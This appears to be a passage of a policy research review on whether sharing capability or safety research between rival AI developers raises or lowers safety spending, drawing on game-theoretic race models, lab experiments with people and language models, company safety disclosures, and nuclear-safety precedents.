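- If h is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, either pattern can last.
- If h is above (1 − g)α, pacing can last but constant racing can't.

In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1. The danger is 0.9, which puts the firms in the middle range. The leader is 0.1 ahead of the follower and exactly at the limit of what safety research can handle. Racing is worth 0.345 to the leader, relative to its current profit. If the follower would keep racing even after drawing level, slowing down is worth only 0.340, so the leader races. If the leader expects the follower to slow down too once they are level, slowing down is worth 0.370 by the paper's equations.

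Under the same equations, a leader that is 0.4 ahead gets only 0.339 from slowing down immediately and would do better to race forever. The two options are equally good at a gap of about 0.29. A transfer that cut the gap from 0.4 to 0.1 would therefore give the leader a reason to slow down at once, because it has to give up its lead while it waits, and a small lead is worth less. A leader with a large lead might do better still by racing for a while and pausing later.

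A smaller gap therefore makes this leader more cautious, the opposite of its effect in the Armstrong model. There, the leader loses the whole prize if the follower overtakes it. In this model it loses only some profit, and the follower has its own reasons to slow down once they are level. American and Chinese developers might not trust each other to slow down. If they don't, the leader must again compare 0.340 with 0.345.

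Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. Suppose each firm sees its rival's progress only when a product comes out, six months late, and g is 0.5. A firm that secretly races for those six months gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival can respond. In the middle range, pacing may then last only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR could shorten it. A leader can let evaluators report how capable its models are without revealing how it trains them, so this openness need not transfer research results.

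### When every result is shared

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) includes transfer in an extreme form. Three equally advanced developers each choose what share of their compute to use for capabilities research. Developers that finish earlier are more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three. Each always uses 5% of its compute for safety research. Slower development helps because it gives safety knowledge more time to build up.

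The table shows the main results. The 75% chance of catastrophe comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and is not an estimate from data.

| | Compute used for capability research | Time to complete the AI transition | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The prize doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One common rule for all | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

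Gan finds that if all three developers publish all their capability findings immediately, they slow to the same pace as under the common rule. Nobody can get ahead, so speed no longer helps anyone win the prize. Each developer's research also advances all three, so each weighs the whole danger its work adds against the benefit of finishing earlier. When they research separately and in secret, each counts only a third of the danger.

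This resembles d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's finding that companies do less research when more of it leaks to rivals. In their model, less research is a loss, but in Gan's it provides extra time for safety.

The result is probably a poor guide to the effects of a single transfer, or even of publishing many papers. Gan points out that developers regain a reason to race if they publish late or keep some work private. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who would read the published findings too. Because its three developers start out equal, it doesn't cover the case where a leader's results reach one follower. The payoffs exclude the money developers earn from customers during the race, which may partly explain why they are willing to cut capability research almost to nothing.

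Two other models include transfer but don't show how it alone affects safety spending. Gan's catch-up equation omits safety spending. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a leader that shares discoveries in exchange for a follower's restraint, so the effect comes from the bargain as well as the transfer.

### When transfer raises or lowers safety spending

For models that do not include a transfer, this table shows the effect of narrowing the gap or, in the two rows based on Emery-Xu and colleagues, of revealing the gap.

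| Condition | Leader's safety spending | Follower's safety spending | Model | Does the model contain transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fastest side always wins, and the lead ends up smaller than e | Falls | Falls | Armstrong and colleagues | No, only the gap varies |
| The fastest side always wins, and the lead stays larger than e | No change | No change | Armstrong and colleagues | No, only the gap varies |
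| A hostile, capable follower draws level and learns to deploy more safely | Rises or stays the same | Rises | Stafford and colleagues | No, only the gap varies |
| A weak or only moderately hostile follower draws level | Falls or stays the same | Falls, because it starts to deploy | Stafford and colleagues | No, only the gap varies |
| The transfer reveals that the two sides are close, and small leads are decisive | Falls | Falls | Emery-Xu and colleagues | No, only the gap and what rivals know vary |
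| The transfer reveals that the two sides are far apart | Rises | Rises | Emery-Xu and colleagues | No, only the gap and what rivals know vary |
| The danger is high enough for pacing, and the leader expects the follower to slow down once level | Rises | No change until it draws level, then rises | Fudenberg and Koh | No, only the gap varies |
| The danger is too low for pacing | No change, both race | No change, both race | Fudenberg and Koh | No, only the gap varies |
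| All developers start level and publish every capability finding at once | Rises, through delay | Rises, through delay | Gan | Yes |

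## What experiments and company records show about safety spending

Race models differ on whether a race becomes safer when a follower catches up. Evidence about what people and companies actually do comes from laboratory games that test related behaviour and from the little that developers publish about their safety work. Nobody seems to have measured safety spending before and after a transfer.

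### A race between pairs of people

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* put online volunteers in charge of imaginary companies racing to develop a technology. Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished. In each round, the two players in a pair chose at the same time between a safe move, which took them forward 1 step, and an unsafe move, which took them forward 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, for an average of nine rounds.

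Players earned 1 point each in a round if both made safe moves and 2 each if both made unsafe ones. If only one player made an unsafe move, that player earned 2.4 points and the other 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2. Unsafe moves were therefore always better in the short run, but they could cost the winner everything earned in the race:

winner's chance of losing everything = maximum risk × share of moves that were unsafe

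Only the winner risked losing everything, and the maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had made unsafe moves half the time faced a 30% risk.

From the second round on, players made unsafe moves 58% of the time. The figure was 64% in the 10% group and 56% in each of the others. Players were no more careful with a maximum risk of 90% than with 60%, although the researchers had predicted they would be. Players' general appetite for risk, measured beforehand, did not predict their moves. The best predictor was the opponent's previous move. If it was unsafe, the odds that a player would make an unsafe move roughly doubled.

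The paper charts how often players made unsafe moves when behind, level and ahead, but doesn't give the percentages. The table roughly estimates the differences by applying the paper's regression coefficients to a hypothetical player who makes an unsafe move 50% of the time when level. The 50% is an arbitrary starting point.

| Moves in the previous round | One step behind | Level | One step ahead |
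|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 57% | 50% | 43% |
| Player safe, opponent unsafe | 52% | 50% | 48% |
| Player unsafe, opponent safe | 46% | 50% | 54% |
| Both unsafe | 45% | 50% | 55% |

Players who were behind took more risks if they had just made a safe move, but fewer if they had just made an unsafe one. Averaged over all four situations, players who were ahead played slightly less safely, but the difference was not statistically significant. The paper's title overstates this evidence. The result for two safe moves only just reached significance (p = 0.048), and was no longer significant when the researchers stopped controlling for each player's first move. They also looked for these patterns after their main predictions had failed, which makes a chance finding more likely.

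If the first row of the table is right, a transfer that helps a follower one step behind to draw level lowers the follower's chance of making an unsafe move from 57% to 50%. It also raises the former leader's chance from 43% to 50%, so the expected number of unsafe moves stays the same. This exact balance comes from the form of the equation and is not a finding. Still, if the experiment is evidence that catching up makes followers more careful, it is equally good evidence that losing a lead makes leaders less careful.

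Players in the experiment advanced through their own moves, without help from others. Because unsafe moves were faster, players who took more risks tended to get ahead. A better test would give extra steps to some randomly chosen followers and compare them with followers who got none.

The game also differs greatly from AI development. A session took about 20 minutes, and players could earn at most £5 on top of a fixed £2. An unsafe move endangered only the player who made it, whereas the race models are mostly about disasters that hurt everyone. Players could not talk to each other. They also learned nothing about the technology as they advanced, so the experiment can't test whether a follower becomes more careful because it understands the technology better.

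### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) reports on seven AI models that played the same game in pairs. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe moves was 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, 56% for the human players and 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite.

The researchers also ran races with three to five players and recorded how two OpenAI models behaved in each position. GPT-5-nano made unsafe moves 20% of the time when leading, 30% in the middle and 33% when last. For GPT-5.4-nano, the figures were 84%, 85% and 87%. But when the prompt described GPT-5-nano's company as run by a risk-taker, the order reversed, and the model made unsafe moves 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last. Pham and colleagues suspect this happened because players who often make unsafe moves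 end up in the lead, a problem that also affects the human results.

The prompt mattered much more than position. Changing the description of the company's executive from very cautious to very risk-seeking increased unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The players also may not have understood the game well. Pham and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the race only 22% of the time. These results are very weak evidence of how a company would respond to a transfer.

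### What developers disclose

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is probably the best collection of records on safety practice. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks, also funded one of the two researchers who ran the human experiment. For the July 2026 edition, it gathered evidence on nine developers up to 3 June, and seven experts graded them. It also sent the companies a survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered.

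None of the nine companies seems to have published its total safety spending, in either money or compute. The institute found some figures for support to outside researchers from three of them, but no grant programmes at Meta, xAI, Mistral or the three Chinese companies. OpenAI committed $7.5 million to an alignment research fund set up by the UK's AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind has a fund that distributes $5 million to $15 million a year, and Anthropic typically gives researchers $1,000 of free model use. OpenAI's $7.5 million is about 0.15% of its 2024 research compute budget, as estimated by Epoch AI, but this leaves out OpenAI's own safety teams, which probably cost far more.

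Staff figures are just as scarce. The survey asked how many technical staff worked mainly on safety research, and only Z.ai gave a number, "10+". Z.ai's team works on immediate product safety, such as stopping users from getting around a model's restrictions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams but did not give their size.

The institute also counted published research papers relevant to extreme risks. The table shows these counts with the overall grades from July and from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published the previous December. The highest possible grade is 4.3.

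| Developer | Grade, Dec 2025 | Grade, July 2026 | Papers, 2023 | Papers, 2024 | Papers, 2025 | Papers, Jan–May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alibaba | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
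| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote 114 of the 127 papers. This doesn't prove that they devote a larger share of their resources to safety, because a company with thirty times the budget could publish thirty times as many papers while spending the same share. But a lack of money can't explain all the followers' low counts, since xAI published none and was valued at about $250 billion when SpaceX bought it in February 2026.

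Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta said outside organisations had tested their latest models for dangerous abilities before release. Z.ai said it had not commissioned any such tests. But OpenAI's outside testers finished after the company's own staff had begun using the model widely.

The same four companies and xAI have published safety frameworks, documents that set out which risks a developer will test for and what it will do if a model becomes too dangerous. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have not, though a company can do safety work without publishing it. Z.ai told the institute that it monitors how its staff use its models and had rehearsed an emergency response within the past year, but nobody outside the company seems to have checked this.

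### Before and after DeepSeek-R1

If DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 made leading developers cut their safety work, or gave other developers reason to do more, the records for 2025 might show some sign of it.

The three leaders published 34 safety papers in 2024 and 38 in 2025. Anthropic accounted for the whole increase, while the other two published slightly fewer. In the first five months of 2026 the three published 20, a rate of 48 a year. Output did not fall, but this is weak evidence that R1 had no effect, because a paper published in 2025 may describe work from 2024. The counts may also be inconsistent over time, because an independent researcher, Zach Stein-Perlman, compiled most of the list up to July 2025 and the institute's staff continued it.

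DeepSeek's safety work evidently didn't become much more visible after R1, even as the company became one of the world's best-known AI developers. It had no papers on the list before R1 and has had none since. In late 2025 it released V3.2, which came close to the best American models, apparently without any safety testing beforehand, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*.

There was more safety activity elsewhere in China. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from a Chinese AI safety organisation, covers January to March 2025 and reports safety commitments by companies and the launch of the China AI Safety & Development Association at an international summit in France. R1 may have encouraged this, but the organisers had scheduled the summit before R1 came out, and the commitments and the new association are not measures of spending.

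The two sets of grades are another before-and-after comparison, over a period when Chinese companies released several strong open-weight models. The three leaders' grades barely changed, while those of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba all fell, DeepSeek's by more than half. However, the grades are expert opinions, and in July the institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use. A company's grade can also fall if its models become more dangerous while its precautions stay the same.

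Some followers have taken new precautions since then. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in October 2026 that ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, had a new safety department. Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights and Moonshot filtered Kimi K3.1 Pro while the companies' own models were getting much better at hacking. This timing fits the idea that a follower spends more on safety once its models are dangerous enough to need it. But no published record shows how much of the improvement came from rivals' research, so it is unclear whether a transfer led to the precautions.

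The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. This is the strongest sign of competitive pressure among leaders. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do, so a transfer could directly affect a leader's safety spending. For example, if a leader promised to pause only while no rival had a similar model, it would no longer be bound to pause once a follower caught up.

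This is decent evidence that leaders pay attention to their rivals, but it doesn't show that transfer caused the competitive pressure. A rival that caught up entirely through its own research would create the same pressure. Competition may also be a convenient excuse for dropping a promise that had become hard to keep. And a weaker promise to pause doesn't necessarily mean less money for safety. Anthropic's yearly count of safety papers, for example, nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025.

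### Regulation, revenue and public pressure

Safety practices could change for reasons unrelated to transfer. Leading developers updated their safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union. The Future of Life Institute thinks the Chinese companies' grades largely reflect China's regulations, not the companies' own initiative. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) also describes Chinese developers as treating safety mainly as a matter of compliance. If a Chinese company expands its safety team after learning a rival's method, it may be responding to a new rule introduced at the same time. Rules don't guarantee good practice, though. Mistral received the lowest grade of the nine companies despite being based in the European Union, which has some of the strictest AI rules.

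Graylin and colleagues also report that some Chinese developers blame a shortage of compute for limited safety testing. Transferring more efficient training methods could ease that shortage. A developer that could train its next model with half the compute might use some of the saved compute for safety tests, or all of it to train a larger model. No published figures show which choice these developers make.

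Customers affect safety spending too. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that sells access to an AI model and several competing firms that build products with it. The firms lose money when the model makes mistakes, such as giving customers bad legal advice, and either side can pay for extra safety training. Competition generally leads the firms to spend more on this training than would maximise the industry's profits. The AI company may spend too little, because it pays the full cost of its safety training but gets only part of the benefit. Suppose $10 million of training would save its customers $15 million, and the company could recover half of that through higher fees. It would gain only $7.5 million, so it wouldn't do the training.

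If Tsoy's model is right, a developer's safety spending could change when it gains business customers or raises its prices, even if its rivals learn nothing. The model covers everyday errors but not catastrophes, and customers are much less likely to notice the risk of a catastrophe or pay to prevent one.

Public pressure can have a similar effect. OpenAI, Google and other developers face a growing number of lawsuits claiming that their chatbots encouraged users to kill themselves. A company might respond by spending more on protecting vulnerable users without doing anything about hacking or biological weapons. Its total safety spending would rise without affecting the risks that matter most in a transfer between frontier developers.

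### What data would be needed

To measure the effect of a transfer, researchers would need each developer's safety spending before and after a known transfer date. The figures should cover money, staff, compute and delays, using the same definition of safety for every developer. Public records fall far short of this. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that developers rarely report results on responsible AI, that their transparency fell in 2025, and that standardised data over time are missing.

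Both the amount spent on safety and its share of the budget matter. If a developer's budget grows from $1 billion to $3 billion and its safety spending from $50 million to $90 million, safety spending has risen by 80% but fallen from 5% to 3% of the budget.

Researchers would also need to compare the recipient with similar developers that did not receive the research result. Suppose a recipient raises the share of its staff working on safety from 5% to 8% in the year after a transfer, while similar companies go from 5% to 7%. If the recipient would otherwise have followed the same trend, the transfer would explain at most about one percentage point of the three-point rise.

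Comparison groups are hard to find, because papers and open-weight models reach everyone on the same day. Thefts and staff moves carry results to particular companies, but outsiders rarely know exactly what the recipient learned. It might be easier to study a developer that suddenly loses access to a rival's work, as some Chinese companies may have when Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation in autumn 2026. A private agreement between two developers to share results would be easier still to study, provided both started recording their safety spending well before it took effect.

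## Sharing safety research with rivals

A leader can also transfer safety results, such as a better filter for dangerous requests or a way to detect when a model deceives its users. The recipient can then spend less to reach a given level of safety, which lowers the risk. But it may also do less safety research of its own, it may deploy riskier systems than it otherwise would, and its models may become more capable as a by-product. These three effects can cancel some or all of the reduction in risk.

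### Cheaper safety and less research by the recipient

Researchers call the extra cost of making a system safe the safety tax (*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, 2023). Suppose a developer with 100 units of compute needs 20 of them for safety training and testing, and a rival shares a method that achieves the same with 5. If the developer uses the 15 units it saves to make its models more capable, its safety spending falls by three quarters, but its precautions work as well as before. A fall in safety spending after a transfer is therefore not always a bad sign.

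The recipient may also cancel research it would otherwise have paid for. Suppose it planned to spend $20 million on detecting deception. It then receives results that would have cost it $15 million to produce, and cuts its own budget to $8 million. It ends up with $23 million worth of knowledge, only $3 million more than it would have had without the transfer. In the two-firm spillover model, companies that act separately likewise do less research when more of it leaks.

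A recipient that cuts its own safety research also becomes worse at understanding other people's, if Cohen and Levinthal are right about absorptive capacity. If the recipient and the developer that shared the research rely on the same method, a flaw in it affects both.

Chinese developers behind the frontier may not have much safety research to cut, judging by how little they have published. Their bigger problem may be a lack of staff who can get a shared method working. Nobody seems to have measured either effect.

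### How bolder deployment cancels a safety gain

*Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) is an interactive model of what happens when competing developers all learn to make AI safer. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains how risk compensation could cancel all the benefit of a safety breakthrough, if developers build more powerful systems until they return to the level of risk they already accept.

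A simple invented example shows how this could happen. A developer chooses how powerful to make its system, p, and each unit of power adds c to the chance of disaster. Its payoff is:

payoff = p^(1/4) × (1 − cp)

In one model, a developer's payoff depends on the value of its system, which rises more slowly as the system gets more powerful, and on the chance of avoiding a disaster. The risk of disaster is cp, where p is the system's power and c is the risk per unit of power. The payoff is highest when this risk is 20%, whatever the value of c. So if a shared result lowers c, the developer makes its system more powerful until the risk is back at 20%.

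It can do this only up to a limit, which Modeling Cooperation calls the performance boundary. Suppose nobody can yet build a system with more than 15 units of power. The table compares this developer with a careless one that ignores the risk and always builds the most powerful system it can.

| Danger per unit of power (c) | Careful developer's risk if it stayed at 10 units | Power it chooses | Its actual risk | Careless developer's risk |
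|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (before the transfer) | 20% | 10 | 20% | 30% |
| 1.6% | 16% | 12.5 | 20% | 24% |
| 1% | 10% | 15 | 15% | 15% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 15 | 7.5% | 7.5% |

A result that lowers the danger per unit from 2% to 1.6% does not change the careful developer's risk. A result that halves the danger would reduce the risk to 10% if the developer changed nothing else, but the developer builds a more powerful system, which brings the risk to 15%. The careless developer gets the full benefit because it is already at the boundary.

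The constant 20% comes from the formula I chose, and a real developer might give up a smaller part of the gain. But the general pattern matches what Modeling Cooperation reports. In the model by Trager and colleagues, small safety improvements may achieve nothing until the cost of safety has fallen far enough for developers to reach the boundary. Improvements help most when developers care little about safety. The model doesn't account for safety results that also help researchers push the boundary outwards.

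People who wear seat belts or bicycle helmets may take more risks, but usually not enough to cancel the whole benefit. Modeling Cooperation expects extra risk-taking to cancel more of the benefit in AI because developers compete, much of the harm from a disaster falls on others, and there may be little regulation.

There is hardly any direct evidence on how sharing safety research affects rivals. *Notes on risk compensation* suggests that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, may have made companies comfortable releasing more capable models because it made them more reliable. This is plausible, but RLHF also makes chatbots more useful, and companies might have released them for that reason alone.

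### When a small improvement is worse than none

Sharing a safety result can even increase the risk in the race model by Stafford and colleagues. In this model, each state deploys its most powerful version of a technology, deploys a weaker one or waits. In one example, one state starts ahead and a weaker version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster.

The table shows how the overall risk changes as the most powerful versions become safer, for two levels of enmity between the states. The risks come from the model's equations, using the equilibrium with the least risk.

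| Chance that a most powerful version causes a disaster | What the states do if enmity is 0.3 | Overall risk, enmity 0.3 | Overall risk, enmity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait, and deploy weaker versions if the follower catches up | 4% | 24% |
| 19% | The leader deploys a weaker version and the follower waits, but both deploy their most powerful versions once level | 10% | 20% |
| 16% | Both deploy their most powerful versions from the start | 17% | 17% |
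| 10% | Both deploy their most powerful versions from the start | 11% | 11% |

If enmity is 0.3, a result that lowers the danger of the most powerful versions from 22% to 16% raises the overall risk from 4% to 17%, because the states stop waiting. Even a result that lowers the danger to 10% leaves the states worse off than before. If enmity is 0.6, both states deploy their most powerful versions in every row, so every improvement helps.

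Sharing a modest safety result can therefore be safer with a bitter rival than with a mild one, even though the bitter rivalry is at least as dangerous in every row of the table.

Modeling Cooperation thinks a safety improvement is very unlikely to raise the overall risk in practice. In the model by Trager and colleagues, this happens only if the improvement works at every level of performance and the winner depends on performance in a particular way. The two models' results differ partly because a developer in the Trager model can adjust performance gradually, while a state in the Stafford model has only a few options, so a small improvement can make the state deploy instead of wait.

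AI developers make both kinds of decision, since they can make a model slightly larger or smaller but must either release its weights or keep them private. A shared safety result seems most likely to backfire when a developer is holding a system back because of one danger and the result removes only part of that danger. For example, a developer that had given a model only to selected defenders, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, might release it to everyone after learning a somewhat better way to block misuse.

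Stafford and colleagues give the example of fully autonomous weapons. Major military powers have avoided using them for fear of killing civilians or escalating a crisis by accident. Partial progress on safety might persuade governments that the weapons are safe enough to use. Researchers could sometimes do better by withholding a result until it reduces the danger substantially. They could also work on making a weaker version safer, so that states choose it over the more powerful one.

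This advice is hard to follow in AI because a leader rarely knows how close a rival is to deploying a system. If the rival will deploy the system anyway, withholding the safety result only makes the deployment more dangerous.

### Which safety research carries the least risk

Some safety methods, such as RLHF, directly make models more capable, which is one reason safety and capability benchmarks often correlate. Tests for dangerous abilities can also help a rival, because testers need techniques that get the best performance out of a model. One such technique, telling a model to "think step by step", improved results on many tasks, and some reasoning models now have it in their standing instructions.

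Both examples come from *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). The paper compares four areas of research by whether cooperation would advance AI capabilities in general or a rival's in particular, reveal sensitive information, or give a partner opportunities to cause harm. The table summarises the paper's reasons.

| Area | Could it advance capabilities? | Could it reveal sensitive information? | Could a partner cause harm? |
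|---|---|---|---|
| Verification, such as checking how much compute a developer used | Unlikely if it only confirms claims that both sides already know about | Inspectors might learn about chips or a data centre's security | A partner could hide a flaw that lets it fake compliance |
| Protocols, such as safety frameworks and standards for reporting incidents | Very unlikely, since they mostly write down existing knowledge | Little, if they avoid national security topics | Not directly, but states may push for standards that favour them |
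| Infrastructure, such as shared computing clusters and research software | Yes, because people can use general tools to build better models | Yes, if it builds on existing national systems | A partner could misuse the compute or insert a backdoor |
| Evaluations, such as tests for dangerous abilities | Not directly, but they can pass on useful techniques and give a developer a target | Yes, for subjects such as cyberattacks | Joint tests may give a partner access to models and testing systems |

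Bucknall and colleagues judge that rivals would find it easier to cooperate on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations. They don't rank the areas within each pair, and they don't advise against cooperating on the harder two.

The details of a project probably matter more than its area. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software framework for running tests, probably reveals nothing sensitive even though it counts as infrastructure. Testing whether a model gives biased answers requires no military secrets, but estimating how badly AI-assisted hackers could damage a country's networks may require detailed knowledge of those networks.

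Partners can also limit what they reveal, as countries do under the Open Skies Treaty when they let others fly over their territory with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. Partners could develop verification tools in public and pay people who find faults, to make hidden flaws easier to find.

The comparison is based on judgement and covers only the risks of cooperation, leaving its benefits for later work. The areas it favours also do the least to make any particular model safer. For example, a common definition of an AI incident would help governments compare reports but would not stop a model from helping an attacker. New methods for training safer models would probably reduce the safety tax more, but they are not among the four areas.

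American and Chinese scientists already share a good deal of AI safety research. Bucknall and colleagues find that since 2017, American researchers have co-written more AI safety papers with researchers in China than with those in any other foreign country. Most American AI safety papers, however, have no foreign authors.

### Locks for nuclear weapons

Rival nuclear powers have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone without the right code from detonating a weapon. Bucknall and colleagues, citing Jeffrey Ding's history *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), say this was possible because both countries clearly benefited from preventing accidental escalation and because the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about American weapons.

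The United States later withheld the same technology from China and Pakistan, The New York Times reported in 2007. The Clinton administration declined to share it with China in the early 1990s for fear of revealing too much about American weapons. The Bush administration refused Pakistan partly for legal reasons, and some officials had the same fear. Pakistan also suspected that American locks might contain a secret switch for disabling its weapons. The United States gave Pakistan other help, including helicopters, night-vision goggles and equipment for detecting nuclear material.

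China and the United States did cooperate on nuclear security in other ways, and in 2016 they opened a joint centre outside Beijing. According to NTI (2026), strategic competition has since derailed official cooperation, but experts from both countries met at the centre in July 2026.

An AI safety method is probably easiest to share if, like the early locks on nuclear weapons, it can be explained without describing the rest of the system. A developer can explain a rule for reporting incidents without revealing how it trains its models, but this is harder for a safeguard that depends on its own training methods. The locks were also easier to share because they add nothing to a bomb's power, whereas a method like RLHF makes the recipient's model more useful.

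### Safety research as part of a pause

Shared safety research could also help rivals keep an agreement. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan models two countries that agree to pause capability research for 36 months and pay for monitoring to deter each other from secretly continuing. Their compute keeps growing during the pause. At the start, a follower that cheated would need 12 months to overtake the leader, but by month 24 it would need only 5.7 months. As the time to catch a cheat shrinks, the countries need more monitoring, which eventually costs more than they gain from cooperating.

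The agreement can last as long as the follower's catch-up time is at least:

shortest workable catch-up time = η × ln[(T − R)/(C − R)] / (C − R)

Gan sets a country's payoff at 2.5 if both countries pause (C), 3.2 if it cheats and gets away with it (T), and 1 if both race (R), and sets the cost of monitoring (η) at 27. With these values, the shortest workable time is 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that level at month 18.9.

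Gan then adds a term to the agreement under which the follower must do as much safety research as the leader, and the countries verify that it does. In a simulation of the full 36-month pause, this lowers the chance of catastrophe from 2.3% to 1.6%, a cut of about a third. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the 10% risk assumed in the payoffs for a mutual pause, which reduces it to 6.8%. C rises to 2.6, the shortest workable time falls to 5.4 months, and the agreement can last until month 25.5. The benefit disappears if checking the safety research raises monitoring costs by more than about 27%.

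The extra 6.6 months depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration. The provision also doesn't require countries to share research, because each could do its own. However, a follower with fewer safety researchers might match the leader more easily if the leader shared its results. Gan assumes that safety research doesn't also improve capabilities. If it did, the follower would catch up sooner and the agreement would end earlier.

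Gan also assumes that a follower that cheats goes back to its own, weaker safety programme. But a country that has learned a safety method can keep using it after breaking the agreement, which makes cheating less dangerous and so more tempting. Gan puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% when one country cheats without being caught. If the shared knowledge lowered that to 16%, T would rise to 3.4 and the shortest workable time would return to 6.9 months, erasing the whole gain.

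## Trading research results for restraint

A leader can also give a follower some of its research results in exchange for the follower's promise to stop its own research. Stafford and Trager's working paper *The IAEA Solution* examines when both sides would keep to such a deal. The title refers to how the IAEA combines civilian nuclear help with inspections.

### The terms of the deal

In the model, two states accumulate basic AI knowledge in equal units, and the leader starts out ahead. A state that accumulates enough discovers transformative AI, a breakthrough that decides the race. Neither state knows in advance how much is enough. Each period has four steps:

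1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs 1.
2. A state that does research may discover one new unit of knowledge. It may also cause a failure, such as an accident with a new product, which hurts both states.
3. If a discovery goes beyond what either state knew before, there is a fixed chance that it is transformative AI, which ends the race.
4. The state that is ahead decides how much of its extra knowledge to share.

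Each unit of knowledge brings a benefit in every period. The states split the benefit if both have the unit, and the leader gets all of it if the follower doesn't. After the race, the winner gets a further benefit in every period and the loser suffers a loss.

Without a deal, both states do research, although the follower may give up if it falls too far behind. Under the deal, only the leader does research, and after each discovery it gives the follower one older unit. For example, if the leader has 12 units and the follower has 10, the leader discovers its 13th and shares the 11th, so the gap stays at two. If the leader fails to share or the follower does any research, both return to racing permanently.

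In exchange for restraint, the follower gets a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research, and the leader is certain to reach transformative AI first. Both suffer fewer failures, because only one of them is trying out new technology. But the leader continues at the same speed, so nobody gains the extra time for safety research that a pause would provide.

### A worked example

Stafford and Trager give an example with these values:

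- a payoff is worth 95% as much if it comes one period later
- research leads to a discovery 40% of the time
- a discovery at the frontier is transformative AI 10% of the time
- each state that does research causes failures that cost both states an average of 0.25 per period
- a unit of knowledge brings 0.9 per period
- winning brings 1 per period, and losing costs 4 per period

A payoff of 1 in every future period is worth 0.95/(1 − 0.95) = 19 today. Losing the race therefore reduces a state's payoff by 76, and a unit of knowledge that both states have is worth 0.45 × 19 = 8.55 to each.

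Under the deal, each period brings a 36% chance of an ordinary discovery, after which the follower receives a unit worth 8.55. There is also a 4% chance that the leader discovers transformative AI, which costs the follower 76. The race continues with a probability of 96%, so the deal is worth this much to the follower:

(0.36 × 8.55 − 0.04 × 76 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.95 × 0.96) ≈ −2.4

The follower expects to lose overall, but it might lose more by racing.

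The same method gives a value of 37.2 for the leader. The leader is most tempted to break the deal just after a discovery, when it has to give up its exclusive hold on an older unit. Sharing that unit lowers its payoff by 8.55 but keeps the deal in place, so sharing is worth 0.95 × 37.2 − 8.55 ≈ 26.8.

The table compares these values with those of racing, which follow from the rules above. All the values exclude what the states earn from knowledge they already have.

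| Gap | Follower stops research | Follower races | Leader shares | Leader stops sharing | Who breaks the deal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.4 | 1.7 | 26.8 | 23.7 | The follower |
| 2 | −2.4 | −4.7 | 26.8 | 26.0 | Nobody |
| 3 | −2.4 | −8.2 | 26.8 | 27.3 | The leader |

The deal works only at a gap of 2, and even then the leader only slightly prefers it. At a gap of 1, the follower has a good enough chance of overtaking the leader to make racing worthwhile. At 3 or more, the leader is too secure to keep trading research results for restraint.

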